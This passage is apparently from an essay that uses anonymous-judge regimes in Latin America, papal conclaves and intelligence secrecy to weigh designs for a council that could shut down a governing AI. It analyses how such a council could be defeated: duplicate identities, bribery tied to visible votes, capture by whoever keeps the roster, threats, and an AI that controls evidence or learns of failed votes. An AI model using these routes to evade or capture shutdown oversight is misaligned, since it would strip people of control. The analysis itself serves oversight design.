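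If González was judge no. 103, the murders took place before 1991, the year most accounts say judges became anonymous. The number may have been her court's, since Colombia numbered its ordinary courts too. The case would then be evidence of how bad the coercion was, but weak evidence about whether hiding judges works.

González had given up the case and left the country, but somebody killed her father anyway. Amnesty International says the killing was widely presumed to be revenge. The relatives of someone on an override council may likewise stay at risk after that person resigns.

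### A light sentence and a hidden judge

An anonymous judge in Cali sentenced Miguel and Gilberto Rodríguez Orejuela, the leaders of the Cali cartel, to 10 and 12 years in prison. Many Colombians suspected that the cartel had bought or threatened the judge, because the sentences were well below the maximum.

A light sentence doesn't prove corruption, since the judge may have had good legal reasons for it, and named judges also pass sentences that the public finds too lenient. But journalists could not look into an anonymous judge's finances or past rulings, so a corrupt judge had little to fear from the press. The same secrecy kept honest judges from clearing their names. Cumaraswamy made a similar point about convictions, writing that it would be hard to tell whether a faceless judge had improper motives.

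Bribing an override council would be harder than bribing this judge, who could set the sentence alone. But if the council refused to shut down a governing AI that was plainly misbehaving, the public would not know whether its members had been bribed, as in Cali. Publishing unsigned reasons for the decision might help, though a bribed member could also write a plausible reason.

Pressure also came from inside the state. Cumaraswamy reported that the military high command pressed prosecutors in the regional courts to pursue suspected guerrillas more vigorously. He also heard allegations that the military had rewarded judges for rulings in its favour. A mirror and a voice distorter do not protect a judge from officials who already know who the judge is or can find out from a colleague.

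Eduardo Umaña, a defence lawyer who had represented about 100 political prisoners, told Cumaraswamy that the worst thing about the regional courts was not being able to see the judge. Umaña had received threats but refused state protection because he believed members of the state's security forces were behind the threats. Secret override holders could end up in a similar position, because a government would be the obvious body to keep the roster of their names and might also have the most to gain from controlling the governing AI.

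### One witness counted as several

In December 1996, a month before the oil workers' union was due to present its demands in pay talks, the authorities arrested twelve of its members and accused them of helping guerrillas blow up pipelines. The arrests were based on the testimony of at least four anonymous informants who had worked with the army.

The Attorney-General, whose office monitors the conduct of public officials, found that some of these witnesses had been "cloned", meaning that the authorities had presented one person two or more times as different witnesses. Cumaraswamy reports that investigators confirmed the practice in several cases involving regular army informants, some of whom earned a monthly wage for testifying. When the union members appealed, the prosecution service agreed that some of the testimony was cloned but refused to cancel the arrest orders.

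Colombian law did not allow a court to convict anyone on the word of a single secret witness. Cloning, which gave one witness two numbers, could get round this safeguard by making that witness look like two who agreed.

A quorum of anonymous override holders has the same weakness, because it works as intended only if each identity belongs to a different person. Suppose one person secretly holds three of the nine identities on a council that needs five consents. An attacker can then trigger the override by capturing that person and two others, rather than five people. Blocking the override also takes five identities, so capturing the same three people is enough. More generally, if one person holds *m* ≤ *k* identities, where *k* is the quorum, an attacker can trigger the override by capturing *k* − *m* + 1 people instead of *k*.

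It would be worse if the official who enrols the holders made some of them up. With five invented holders, that official could trigger or block the override alone, without threatening or bribing anybody, while the published rule still required five of nine.

The known clones in Colombia were witnesses, not judges: one person gave statements under several numbers. The fingerprints on those statements could in principle have exposed the duplicates, but someone independent of the prosecution would have had to compare them and have had the power to throw the duplicates out. The Attorney-General did find the clones, but the union members stayed under arrest. A council of nine would be easier to check than thousands of informants, but the checking would still have to be done by someone other than the body that enrolled the members.

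### When the secrecy ended

Anonymity expired for the 57 remaining judges on June 30, 1999. The Associated Press interviewed one of them, a 41-year-old who had questioned the Rodríguez Orejuela brothers through one-way glass. He was less worried about the drug barons than about the young hired killers he had put in prison, who he thought had nothing to lose.

His protection had already shrunk from 18 bodyguards to one over six years. He still used an armoured car and took a different route to work each day, but his office had no bulletproof door or windows. None of the judges had resigned so far, and the president of the council that oversaw them said they would continue to receive armed protection.

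An override council that planned to publish its members' names after ten years would create the same fear. Members might make more enemies with each decision, and the government would probably become less interested in paying for their guards once they left office. Members who expected this might avoid any decision that a dangerous person would remember, which would weaken the override years before the council published any names.

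Colombia tried to soften the change by not revealing which judge had worked on which case. The judges doubted that this would stop criminals from finding out. Such secrecy might somewhat protect 57 people who had handled thousands of cases between them, but it would give much less protection to nine people who had made one famous decision to shut down a governing AI.

Under a new law, lawyers and defendants would learn the judges' identities from July 1, but some prosecutors and witnesses could stay anonymous, according to The New York Times' *Secretive Colombian Courts Survive Protests Over Rights* (1999). The law extended the special courts for eight years, and the justice minister resigned in protest. Colombia's Constitutional Court later struck down much of the law.

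It is unclear whether anyone took revenge on the 57 judges. The International Commission of Jurists' *Colombia* counted at least 64 attacks on judges, lawyers and prosecutors between February 2000 and November 2001. That is about 35 a year, not far below the yearly average of 40 victims that Bonilla Pardo found for 1979 to 1991, although the two counts may define an attack differently. The figure covers the whole legal profession, so it shows that Colombia was still dangerous for judges after the 57 lost their anonymity, but not whether losing it made them less safe.

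## Peru's anonymous courts and later revivals: what happened when nobody could check the judges

Colombia hid its judges' identities mainly from drug traffickers and guerrillas. Peru began hiding its judges' identities in 1992, just after the president took control of the courts, and hundreds of innocent people went to prison. Peru is the strongest case against giving power to people whose names are secret, although its courts had many other faults.

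### Judges whom the government could dismiss

On April 5, 1992, President Alberto Fujimori closed Congress, purged the judiciary and curbed the press. Guerrilla violence was getting worse, especially around Lima, and the ordinary courts had dealt with it badly. A month later he issued Decree-Law 25,475, which sent terrorism cases to judges known in Latin America as "faceless." Under Article 15, the names of judges, prosecutors and court staff were secret, and rulings carried codes instead of signatures, according to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Administration of Justice and Rule of Law*.

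Human Rights Watch's *Presumption of Guilt* (1996) describes small courtrooms inside high-security prisons. As in Colombia, a one-way mirror hid the judges and a distorter disguised their voices. Serving military officers in hoods or ski masks tried treason cases, which carried heavier penalties. At one air force base, soldiers also put hoods on the defence lawyers and made them address the court while facing a large cupboard or bookshelf.

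Despite these measures, the government knew who the judges were. They came from the judges already working in each district, and outside Lima the executive could still dismiss any judge or prosecutor at will in 1996, because all of them held provisional posts. One result, defence lawyers told Human Rights Watch, was a sharp rise in convictions after the courts received instructions to be tougher. The instructions followed press coverage of a community leader's claim that released terrorists were active in his slum.

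That account is second-hand and comes from lawyers who were losing cases. But it would have been hard to check, because a reporter could not call a judge known only by a code and ask whether the instructions had arrived.

Anonymity may not have made Peru's judges much safer. According to the Wilson Center's *Blind Justice Always Has a Face*, the UN's special rapporteur found that the judges did not feel secure under the system and that their identities were relatively easy to discover.

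### How many innocent people went to prison

A 1994 census by Peru's prison service counted 5,003 prisoners charged with or convicted of terrorism or treason, almost a quarter of the prison population. It classed 66% of them as members of the Shining Path, the main guerrilla group, and 10% as members of the smaller Túpac Amaru Revolutionary Movement. The other 24%, about 1,200 people, had no determined affiliation. Human Rights Watch thought it reasonable to assume that these were roughly the prisoners who were innocent or had helped the guerrillas against their will.

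Since 1992, the Coordinadora, an alliance of Peruvian human rights groups, had given legal help to 1,390 people it considered unjustly accused. In December 1995, 607 of them were still in prison. Human Rights Watch estimated that the number of innocent prisoners was unlikely to be below 500 and might be much higher.

These figures come from campaigners, who chose which cases to take, but the government eventually acted as if the figures were about right. In 1996, under pressure from human rights groups, it created a review commission under the national ombudsman, and 502 people left prison on the commission's advice. That is about a tenth of the 1994 total, although the two counts cover different periods.

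*Jueces sin rostro* (Brito Melgarejo, 2025), a chapter on anonymous judges, gives a larger figure, an estimate by civil organisations that the courts sentenced about 1,400 innocent people. This is suspiciously close to the Coordinadora's 1,390, which covered people accused, whether or not a court had sentenced them.

Officials knew about the problem years before they acted. In September 1994 the special prosecutor for terrorism admitted there had been unfair arrests but said "one can't cry over spilled milk."

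### How much of the harm came from anonymity

Secret names do not explain all 502 cases. The police could hold a terrorism suspect for fifteen days and cut off all outside contact. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights received many consistent complaints that the police used this time to torture suspects into signing confessions, which later became the main evidence for convicting them. The police also chose the charges, and in practice prosecutors endorsed them.

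The law banned the police and soldiers who had interrogated a suspect from testifying at trial, so the defence had almost no way to prove that a confession was forced. Other evidence came from secret witnesses, many of whom said they were repentant guerrillas. Fujimori blamed the unjust detentions on judges and prosecutors who had misapplied the law that rewarded repentance. Until late 1993, a judge who was convinced at the investigation stage that a suspect was innocent could not order the suspect's release.

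A judge whose name was public would have faced all the same rules. The table gives a rough estimate of what publishing the judges' names would have changed.

| Feature of the courts | Harm | Would public names have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen days in police hands | Torture and false confessions | Hardly |
| Ban on questioning police and soldiers | Forced confessions stood unchallenged | No |
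| Investigations of 50 days at most | Too little time to find witnesses | No |
| Judges borrowed from land and civil courts | Poor assessment of evidence | Partly, since lawyers could have objected to them |
| Instructions from the executive | More convictions | Perhaps, if reporters had compared each judge's rulings |
| Codes instead of names | No challenges for bias and no penalty for bad work | Yes |

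Anonymity therefore probably did more to let the wrongful convictions continue than to cause them. Human Rights Watch pointed out that nobody could identify and punish a corrupt or incompetent judge, or publicly credit a good one. It also largely blamed the secrecy measures for the public's ignorance of what the courts were doing.

The codes directly caused at least one kind of harm. In 1995 the Supreme Court ordered retrials for hundreds of prisoners whom lower courts had acquitted. In the great majority of cases the fault was purely technical, such as a failure to record the judges' code numbers at the start of a session. The police rearrested many of these people to await their new trials. Similarly, a court could annul a secret override council's properly conducted vote to shut down a governing AI because a clerk had recorded one member's code wrongly.

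Defence lawyers also told Human Rights Watch about a visitor to the Miguel Castro Castro prison in Lima who went through the wrong door and ended up on the judges' side of the mirror. The judges' seats were empty, and through the glass he could see a lawyer pleading for a client.

The story may be a legend, and the lawyers who repeated it complained that they had no way of knowing. If an override council published only unsigned reasons, the public would be equally unable to tell whether nine people had argued over the decision or whether one official, or the AI itself, had written the text.

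Events after the anonymous civilian courts closed give some support to the case for naming judges. The review commission's final report, published in 2000, praised the court that took over their cases for its "commitment to respecting fundamental rights", and more than 600 people won acquittals between August 1996 and December 1999. But the guerrilla threat had shrunk by then, the government was under more scrutiny, and suspects had regained the right to see a lawyer from the moment of arrest. Any of these changes could have raised the number of acquittals.

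### What the Inter-American Court objected to

In *Castillo Petruzzi v. Peru*, decided in May 1999, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that trial before secret judges in itself violates the right to a competent, independent and impartial tribunal. *Los “jueces sin rostro”* (México Evalúa, 2025), a policy brief by a Mexican think tank, explains the reasoning. Defendants who do not know who is judging them cannot assess whether that person is suitable and competent, or find out whether there are grounds for recusal (removing a judge from a case for bias or a personal interest). They therefore cannot properly defend themselves before an independent tribunal.

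This argument does not require proof that any particular judge was biased, because the court treats the defendant's inability to find out as the violation. It has used the same reasoning in several later cases against Peru. In 2004 it held that the involvement of anonymous officials had made an adequate defence impossible for Lori Berenson, whom a military court had tried over alleged links to the Túpac Amaru group.

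In General Comment 32, its guidance on fair trials, the UN Human Rights Committee says it is still a problem that defendants don't know who their judges are, even if an independent authority has verified the judges' identity and status on their behalf, as supporters of secrecy might propose. The committee adds that anonymous courts tend to have other faults, such as shutting out the public and forbidding questions to the police, both of which were true of Peru's courts.

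The ruling protects the rights of a person on trial. A governing AI facing shutdown is not obviously in that position, so those rights don't settle whether an override council's members should be named. But the practical point about bias still applies fairly well. A committee might vet the finances of nine secret members and still not know that one of them had an old feud with the minister who wanted the AI shut down. If the names were published, a rival or former colleague might recognise the conflict at once.

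### El Salvador: afraid of whom?

El Salvador's government also gained control over senior judges before the country began hiding judges' names. In May 2021 the legislature removed the attorney general and the five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber and replaced them with allies of the executive, according to Human Rights Watch's *El Salvador*. In March 2022, as President Nayib Bukele's state of emergency against gangs began, the legislature added Article 73-A to the criminal procedure code. Brito Melgarejo explains that this article lets courts replace judges' names and identifying details in documents with a number or another code.

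Blanco, a former magistrate, raised the same doubt as the Peruvian lawyers. He says in El Salvador Now's *Former magistrates doubt that real judges are judging prisoners of the regime* (2023) that nobody knows "whether it is a judge who is issuing a ruling", and defendants cannot object to a judge they cannot identify.

Since December 2025, El Salvador's courts have been trying gang suspects in large groups. The authorities have arrested more than 92,000 people under the state of emergency. The government has asked the courts to seal the cases, but *Mass trials without due process in El Salvador* (Avelar, 2026) draws on four leaked or otherwise obtained indictments covering 1,226 defendants, and on interviews with about a dozen defence lawyers. Its headline quotes the remark "Judges are afraid. They're convicting everyone."

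The judges in El Salvador's mass trials appear to be anonymous. *In El Salvador's mass trials, 'the innocent pay for the guilty'* describes an air conditioning technician arrested on his way to work as facing "a faceless court" and "an anonymous judge".

Judges who convict everyone out of fear are more likely to fear someone who wants convictions than to fear the gangs, since fear of the gangs would give them a reason to acquit gang members. The obvious candidate is the government, which presumably knows who the judges are.

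This evidence is limited because the remark appears in a report that relied on defence lawyers and court records rather than judges' own accounts of themselves. The high number of convictions may also have other causes. The government's reforms abolished the preliminary hearings at which judges could throw out weak cases, and prosecutors no longer have to prove what each defendant did, so even fearless judges might convict most people.

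### Mexico: neither bribe nor bullet

Other governments have also tried anonymous judges. México Evalúa lists Rio de Janeiro in 2019 and Ecuador in 2020, and a Peruvian congressman has proposed reviving his country's anonymous courts. Mexico has amended its constitution, and since September 2024 Article 20 has allowed the body that administers the federal courts to protect the identity of judges in organised crime cases, under a procedure that a later law must set out.

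Mexican judges face real danger. One received a funeral wreath, and in a survey that Brito Melgarejo cites, 21% of participating judges said they had been attacked or threatened in the previous ten years.

Ricardo Monreal, then a leading senator in the governing party, Morena, had argued for anonymous judges in a newspaper column in December 2022, after a judge was murdered in the state of Zacatecas. He used the phrase "neither silver nor lead", a play on the traffickers' offer of a bribe or a bullet, and said that judges in faceless courts would no longer be easy to bribe or kill. President Claudia Sheinbaum's government later gave a similar justification for the bill to implement the constitutional clause.

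México Evalúa replies that no data show that hiding judges protects their integrity. It points out that Mexico has not effectively carried out its 2012 law to protect people involved in criminal trials, and asks why the government does not try that first. It expects secrecy to make matters worse by weakening the state's incentive to pay for proper security.

The lack of data is a weaker objection to secrecy than it sounds, because nobody has shown that secrecy fails either. Colombia's record on protecting its judges can be read both ways. The point about incentives is more troubling. A code number costs far less than a bodyguard, so a government short of money could easily give judges code numbers instead of bodyguards. It could save money on an override council in the same way, leaving the members with no protection if their names leaked.

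Monreal's slogan also claims too much about bribes, since secrecy does not stop a corrupt judge from approaching a cartel.

Mexico has another problem of its own, because the constitutional reform that allowed judges to be anonymous also made them stand for election. The Wilson Center calls this combination paradoxical. Candidates have to make their names known to voters before they can become anonymous judges. A gang that wanted to find the judge in a particular case could start from the published list of winners, which leaves only a small number of people to consider.

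Sheinbaum sent the implementing bill to the Senate in June 2025. It would let the court administration body assess the risks and decide on protective measures, including secrecy. In December the bill was still in Senate committees, according to Diputados Morena's *Agenda Legislativa 2026* (2025), the legislative programme of the governing party's deputies. The deputies expected to take it up in 2026.

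On September 17, 2026, Javier Corral, a Morena senator who chairs the Mexican Senate's justice committee, revealed an agreement to stop the plan for anonymous judges, according to *Con elección judicial, México perdió 60% de jueces en materia civil* (Robles de la Rosa, 2026). In *El Senado escucha, pero a veces no hace caso a nadie* (Calibre800, 2026), he says that talks with the president led to a decision to rewrite the whole code of criminal procedure instead. *Javier Corral revela que la elección judicial de 2025 dejó fuera* (Díaz, 2026) describes the move as a pause, and the constitutional clause is still in force.

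There are therefore arguments about Mexico's anonymous judges but no results yet. Even so, the state of Quintana Roo has already copied the clause into its own constitution, although organised crime is a matter for the federal courts.

### Pressure from whoever keeps the roster

Peru and El Salvador suggest that secrecy may protect override holders from outsiders but leave them more exposed to whoever keeps the list of their names.

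Suppose the president's office keeps the roster for a council of nine, any five of whom can shut down a governing AI. The AI has begun to favour the president's party, and the president wants to keep it running. Dismissing five members in a month would cause an uproar if their names were public. If the names are secret, the office can quietly replace five members with loyal ones without changing the published five-of-nine rule. It may not need to replace anyone, because it can phone the existing members and remind them that it pays their salaries.

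A member who received such a call would have few ways to resist. Complaining in public would reveal who they were, exposing them to other enemies, and might also be a crime. The other eight members could not help if they did not know who their colleague was. A named judge under the same pressure could at least talk to a newspaper or a bar association, and people would know whom to defend.

Peru and El Salvador are seriously flawed evidence for this, because both governments also removed judges whose names were public. Fujimori purged judges openly, and El Salvador's legislature publicly removed five well-known magistrates. Publishing judges' names protects people from their own government only if someone who sees the abuse, such as an opposition party or an independent court, has the power to act on it. Fujimori had closed Congress, and Bukele's allies controlled the legislature.

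In both countries, the government had tightened its hold on the judiciary before it hid the judges' identities, so neither case can show that secrecy caused the loss of independence. Peru's experience supports the narrower conclusion that secrecy made pressure on the judges harder to detect and their mistakes slower to correct. Colombia's experience gives this some independent support, because the military there pressured anonymous prosecutors even though the Constitutional Court was willing to strike down much of the system.

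A fairer test would need secret officials whose names were held by a body that the government could neither dismiss nor threaten. If those officials resisted the government about as well as named ones do, the problem in Peru was mainly who held the list. If they gave in as easily as Peru's judges did, secrecy itself would look more dangerous.

An override council could reduce the risk by separating the jobs that Peru's executive combined. The body that kept the roster would have no say over appointments, pay or dismissals, and the law could require it to publish how many members joined and left each month, without naming them. The public would then notice if five members suddenly left, but would still know nothing about the telephone calls.

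## The papal conclave: known electors, secret votes

Peru's government could put pressure on its anonymous judges because it knew who they were and the public did not. When Catholic cardinals elect a pope in a conclave, everyone knows who they are, and only their votes are secret. An override council could work the same way. Outsiders could look into each member's finances and loyalties, while an attacker would struggle to find out whether a bribe or a threat had worked.

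*Universi Dominici Gregis* (John Paul II, 1996) sets out most of the current conclave rules, and *Normas Nonnullas* (Benedict XVI, 2013) tightened several of them.

### From the published list to the smoke

Only cardinals who were under 80 when the papacy fell vacant may vote. Popes have sometimes appointed cardinals in secret, usually to protect clergy living under hostile governments, but these cardinals cannot vote unless the pope has published their appointment. In May 2025, 133 of the 135 eligible cardinals took part in the conclave that followed the death of Pope Francis.

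The public list of electors was useful even before the vote. Cardinal Giovanni Angelo Becciu gave up his rights as a cardinal in 2020 over a financial scandal but later said he would try to take part. The cardinals discussed his status for several days until he agreed to stay out. If the electors had been secret, even from each other, perhaps nobody would have noticed the problem.

The cardinals normally wait 15 to 20 days for everyone to arrive. They then move into a guesthouse inside the Vatican. They may not phone, write to or talk with outsiders, and they may not read newspapers, listen to the radio or watch television. Anyone who meets a cardinal by chance may not speak to him. Technicians search the Sistine Chapel for recording equipment, and in 2025 workers also hid signal jammers under a temporary floor.

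Each cardinal writes one name on a slip of paper, disguising his handwriting as far as he can, and folds the slip twice. He carries it to the altar, holding it up so everyone can see it, swears that he is voting for the man he thinks should be elected, and drops it into a container. Three cardinals chosen by lot count the slips. If there are too many or too few, they burn them all unread and everyone votes again. Otherwise they read out every name, and three other cardinals check the count. Then they burn the slips, along with any notes of the results. The crowd outside sees white smoke if there is a new pope and black smoke if there isn't.

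The winner needs two thirds of the votes. In 2025 that meant 89 of 133, so any 45 cardinals could have blocked a candidate. The cardinals elected Robert Prevost, who became Leo XIV, on the fourth ballot, which took place on the second day.

John Paul II's original rules let a simple majority elect the pope after about thirty failed ballots. A group with just over half the votes could therefore refuse to compromise and wait for the threshold to drop. Benedict XVI removed this option, so a pope now always needs two thirds of the votes. An override council with a similar fallback would have the same weakness. If shutting down the AI took seven of nine members but only five after a month of deadlock, five members could shut it down by holding out for a month.

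Anyone who buys or sells votes in a conclave is automatically excommunicated, but the election still stands. John Paul II kept such elections valid so that people couldn't use an allegation of bribery to challenge the new pope. The same reasoning applies to an override. If a single bribe made a shutdown invalid, someone who wanted the AI back on could bribe one member to vote for the shutdown and then reveal the payment.

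### The emperor's veto

For centuries, the Catholic monarchs of France, Spain and Austria claimed a right to veto candidates for pope, and each used a friendly cardinal to announce the veto. The Church never formally recognised the right, but the cardinals often thought it wise to give way.

The last veto came on August 2, 1903. Cardinal Jan Puzyna, the bishop of Kraków, announced that Emperor Franz Joseph of Austria objected to Mariano Rampolla, who was leading with 29 of the 62 votes and needed 42. Rampolla protested. His total held at 29, rose to 30 that afternoon, then fell to 24, 16 and finally 10 as the cardinals elected Giuseppe Sarto.

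The veto may not have decided the result. The conclave's secretary later said that Rampolla would probably have lost anyway, because most of the cardinals wanted a more conservative pope. But according to one account from the period, Rampolla's supporters had to consider how awkward it would be for a new pope to take office against the emperor's wishes.

The secret ballot didn't protect against this kind of pressure. Franz Joseph didn't need to know how any cardinal had voted, because he could see who became pope and treat the Church accordingly. In January 1904 Sarto, now Pius X, forbade cardinals to pass on a ruler's veto, even as a mere wish, on pain of excommunication. John Paul II kept the ban and extended it to interference by any group or individual.

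The ban works by keeping the message from reaching the electors, which would be harder with an override council. If hospitals and power stations depended on a governing AI, the council's members would already know what might happen if they shut it down, so nobody would need to threaten them.

### Why a briber wants to see the vote

Suppose shutting down a governing AI requires the consent of five of nine council members, and a company wants to keep the AI running. If the votes are public, the company can offer each member money to vote against the shutdown and pay only those who do.

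Public votes also allow a much cheaper trick, which the economist Ernesto Dal Bó described in *Bribing Voters* (2007). The company promises each member $10 million for a decisive refusal and $1,000 for any other. Each member then earns more by refusing than by consenting, whatever the others do. If the members care only about money, all nine refuse, no single refusal is decisive, and the company controls the council for $9,000.

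A secret ballot defeats both offers, because the company can't tell who refused. The company can still promise to pay members if the AI stays on, but a member's vote affects that payment only if exactly four of the other eight consent. In every other case the member gets the same amount either way, and might as well vote honestly.

The table shows how much this raises the price for a member who would cast a dishonest public vote for $1 million, if the other eight are honest and decide independently.

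| Chance that each of the others consents | Chance that this member's vote is decisive | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | $3.7 million |
| 70% | 14% | $7.3 million |
| 90% | 0.5% | $218 million |

Bribery is therefore most expensive when the case for a shutdown is obvious, which is also when a corrupt refusal would do the most damage.

This protection mostly disappears if the corrupt members know about each other. Suppose the company has already bought four members, and the fifth knows it. If each of the four honest members is 90% likely to consent, the fifth member's vote is decisive 66% of the time, and the price falls to about $1.5 million. This is a good reason to copy another conclave rule, which forbids cardinals to make pacts or promises about their votes but lets them exchange views about the candidates.

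A secret ballot protects less well against threats than against bribes. Suppose an attacker threatens to harm every member's family if the council shuts down the AI. A 27% chance of casting the decisive vote makes a bribe much less attractive, but few parents would accept a 27% chance of bringing that harm on their child. Unlike a bribe, a threat also requires no payment if it works.

The ballot must also stay secret when a voter wants to reveal it. A member who can photograph a completed ballot can sell the vote or be threatened into producing the photograph. John Paul II banned recording devices from the conclave for a similar reason, to protect the cardinals from threats to their freedom of decision.

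A published count reveals something about how each member voted, even when the vote is not unanimous. If a council announces a vote of eight to one, an attacker can be 89% sure that any particular member was in the majority. The conclave's smoke reveals less, because it shows only whether someone reached two thirds. If a council announced only that it had reached its quorum of five out of nine, an attacker would know that at least 56% of the members had consented. With a quorum of seven the figure would be 78%, and with nine it would be 100%. A higher quorum therefore exposes the members more when they use the override.

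Secret votes protect corrupt members as well as honest ones. The public could investigate a named member who suddenly bought a large house, but could not connect the house to a vote. Cardinals swear as they vote that Christ will be their judge, which may restrain a believer, but a government could not rely on such an oath for an override council.

### How well the secret holds

Five months after the 2005 conclave, the Italian journalist Lucio Brunelli published what he said was an anonymous cardinal's diary of the voting. It recorded 47 votes for the winner, Joseph Ratzinger, on the first ballot and 65 on the second, according to The Honolulu Advertiser. On the third ballot, Ratzinger had 72 and Jorge Bergoglio, the future Pope Francis, had 40, the Sun Journal reported. Blocking a candidate took 39 of the 115 votes, so Bergoglio's supporters could have stopped Ratzinger. Ratzinger won on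 the next ballot with 84, according to HeraldNet's *Release of cardinal’s diary breaks secrecy on pope’s election*.

The diary may not be genuine. Brunelli said other cardinals had confirmed the numbers, but the Vatican analyst Sandro Magister doubted the diary, according to Catholic News Agency's *Vatican analyst questions reported Conclave "diary"*. CSUN's *Sede Vacante 2005*, a university web page, calls the reports unconfirmed and notes that people later took them as fact.

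The secrecy of the 2025 conclave lasted less than a year. A book by the journalists Gerard O'Connell and Elisabetta Piqué, based partly on interviews with cardinals, reported that Prevost won with 108 votes. Interaksyon's *Cardinal found with phone during secret conclave to elect Pope Leo* (2026) adds that journalists commonly coax such details out of cardinals in the years after a conclave. According to the book, security officials detected a phone signal in the chapel just before the first vote, and an elderly cardinal found that he had left his phone in his pocket. Nothing suggests he meant to use it, but a cardinal who wanted to prove his vote to a briber would need such a device.

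Uneven penalties may be part of the reason for the leaks. Under Benedict XVI's amendments, support staff who reveal anything about the voting incur automatic excommunication. The articles that order cardinals to keep silent name no penalty and appeal to their consciences, although the Honolulu Advertiser wrote that cardinals face excommunication too.

These leaks are less damaging than they look because the published figures are totals for each candidate, which a briber can't use to check whether a particular cardinal voted as agreed. The totals are also unreliable. Some early reports gave Cardinal Pietro Parolin more than 40 votes on the first ballot in 2025, while the book put him between 20 and 30, behind Péter Erdő of Hungary, according to the National Catholic Reporter.

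Detailed totals could still help a briber, who could tell a cardinal to vote for a particular outsider on the first ballot and then look for that name in a leaked count. The 2005 diary was detailed enough for this. It recorded a single vote for Bernard Law, who had resigned as archbishop of Boston over the Church's sexual abuse scandal. Members of a council that voted only yes or no could not signal in this way.

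The conclave therefore seems to keep individual votes secret fairly well, although the cardinals talk. Burning the slips probably protects secrecy more than the oath does, because a cardinal who breaks his oath still doesn't know how the others voted. The only official record that survives is a sealed list of results, which nobody may open without the pope's permission and which wouldn't show him who opposed him.

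Known electors also make it easier to catch extra votes. In 2025, the 133 cardinals in the chapel could see one another, and there had to be 133 slips. In the decisive round, the count came out wrong because someone had accidentally cast a double ballot, and the cardinals had to vote again, the National Catholic Reporter recounts. In Colombia, by contrast, one secret witness could pass as several because few people could check.

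### What publicity does to a discussion

An override council would also have to decide whether to publish its discussions. Conclaves have always been private, so they can't show how publicity would change them, but the US Federal Reserve is a useful comparison. Its Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, had long taped its meetings to help staff write the minutes. Most members didn't learn until October 1993 that the staff kept the transcripts. The Fed then agreed to publish them about five years after each meeting.

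Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat studied the effect in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2018). They used transcripts to compare what members said when members expected privacy with what they said when they expected publication. They sorted the words into topics with software, then measured how many topics each member raised, how often members cited figures and joined in the discussion, and how closely members followed the topics of the chairman, Alan Greenspan.

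The economy and the committee's membership also changed between the two periods, so a simple comparison of the periods would be misleading. The researchers therefore looked at whether publicity affected newer members more than experienced ones, since anything that affected both groups equally would cancel out. Newer members had more reason to worry about their reputations, so they should have reacted more strongly.

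Hansen, McMahon and Prat found two effects, which they call discipline and conformity. When the committee discussed the state of the economy, newer members raised more topics and cited more data, which suggests that they prepared better (discipline). When it debated interest rates, newer members joined in less, raised fewer topics and stayed closer to Greenspan's (conformity).

To compare the two effects, Hansen, McMahon and Prat measured how much a member's topics reappeared in what others said later. Newer members became more influential by this measure after 1993, so the researchers concluded that the benefit of discipline probably outweighed the harm from conformity.

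That conclusion may not apply to an override council. The study measured what members talked about, not whether they made better decisions, and those members risked embarrassment rather than their lives. Conformity would also be more dangerous on the council, which might matter most when one member has to argue that an apparently successful AI is going wrong.

The five-year delay was too short to make members talk as if nobody would ever read their words. A longer delay might preserve more candour, but it would be hard to hold members accountable if they had retired or died before publication.

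In the Fed study, the benefits appeared mainly in the discussion of evidence and the drawbacks in the discussion of policy. A council could therefore publish its review of the evidence after a few years, with names, and keep the final argument and vote private. The study did not test this arrangement, and members might save their real opinions for the private part.

### A conclave that never ends

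The 2025 conclave began 16 days after Pope Francis died and took two days, whereas an override council might have to act at any time and within an hour.

Nobody could keep nine people away from their families and the news for ten years. Members of a larger named pool could instead take turns, nine at a time, living in a guarded building for two weeks. That would make them harder to threaten while on duty, but attackers would know where to find all nine, as they did with the judges at Colombia's Palace of Justice.

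Isolation would also cut override holders off from information. Cardinals can manage without newspapers because they do most of their research beforehand. In 2025 they held twelve preparatory meetings, with full access to the press between meetings. Override holders would need fresh evidence about what the AI was doing, and the AI might control much of that evidence, so they would need their own inspectors and a way to hear from outsiders. Threats could also reach them through these channels.

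Paper ballots would suit a standing council well. Nine people in one room could vote and count in a few minutes, and even an AI that could read every network would find it hard to read a folded ballot. Members in different cities would have to vote electronically and would need cryptography to hide who had consented.

A standing council would also have to decide when to vote. If it voted only when a member raised the alarm, the AI could learn from news of a failed vote that some members wanted to shut it down. The council could avoid this by voting every week and announcing only whether the AI would stay on. A missing voting slip would also show that one of the nine members had stopped turning up.

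## Intelligence officers and Britain's nuclear deputies: secret names under a public chain of command

Unlike a conclave, an intelligence service hides the names of most of its staff. Its chief is publicly named and answers for what they do, and a few outsiders can inspect the files. An override council could try the same arrangement, with secret members and a publicly known person who answers for them.

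### What exposed Richard Welch

On December 23, 1975, gunmen from the Greek left-wing group 17 November killed Richard Welch, the head of the CIA's staff in Greece, outside his house in Athens. Welch posed as an ordinary diplomat, but the *Athens News* had printed his name and address a month earlier. Before that, *CounterSpy*, an American magazine run by critics of the CIA, had named him as the agency's chief in Peru.

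CIA officials blamed *CounterSpy*. But an East German book had listed Welch as a CIA man in 1968, and earlier station chiefs had lived in his Athens house. The agency had warned him that people knew about the house, and he moved in anyway. Anyone who watched it could have found the station chief without the magazine, so it is hard to say how much the magazine added to the danger.

An override council could make the same mistake by giving each new member the previous member's guarded flat or driver. An attacker who had found one member could then wait for the next.

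### What the 1982 Act punishes

Welch's murder helped persuade Congress to pass the Intelligence Identities Protection Act in 1982. The act makes it a crime to reveal the identity of a "covert agent", a term that originally meant mainly intelligence staff with classified identities who were serving abroad or had done so in the previous five years. The penalties depend on how the offender learned the identity.

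| Who reveals the name | What prosecutors must show | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with authorised access to classified information that identifies the agent | They revealed it on purpose, knowing that the government was hiding the agent | 15 years (10 until 2010) |
| Someone who learned the name as a result of access to other classified information | The same | 10 years (5 until 2010) |
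| Anyone else | A pattern of activities meant to expose agents, with reason to believe it would harm US intelligence work | 3 years |

Congress aimed the third offence at publications like *CounterSpy*. A reporter who named one agent in a story about something else would probably not be guilty of it. The first person convicted under the Act was Sharon Scranage, a CIA clerk in Ghana who had given names to her boyfriend. A similar law might deter a clerk from selling the names of override holders, but it would hardly deter a foreign state.

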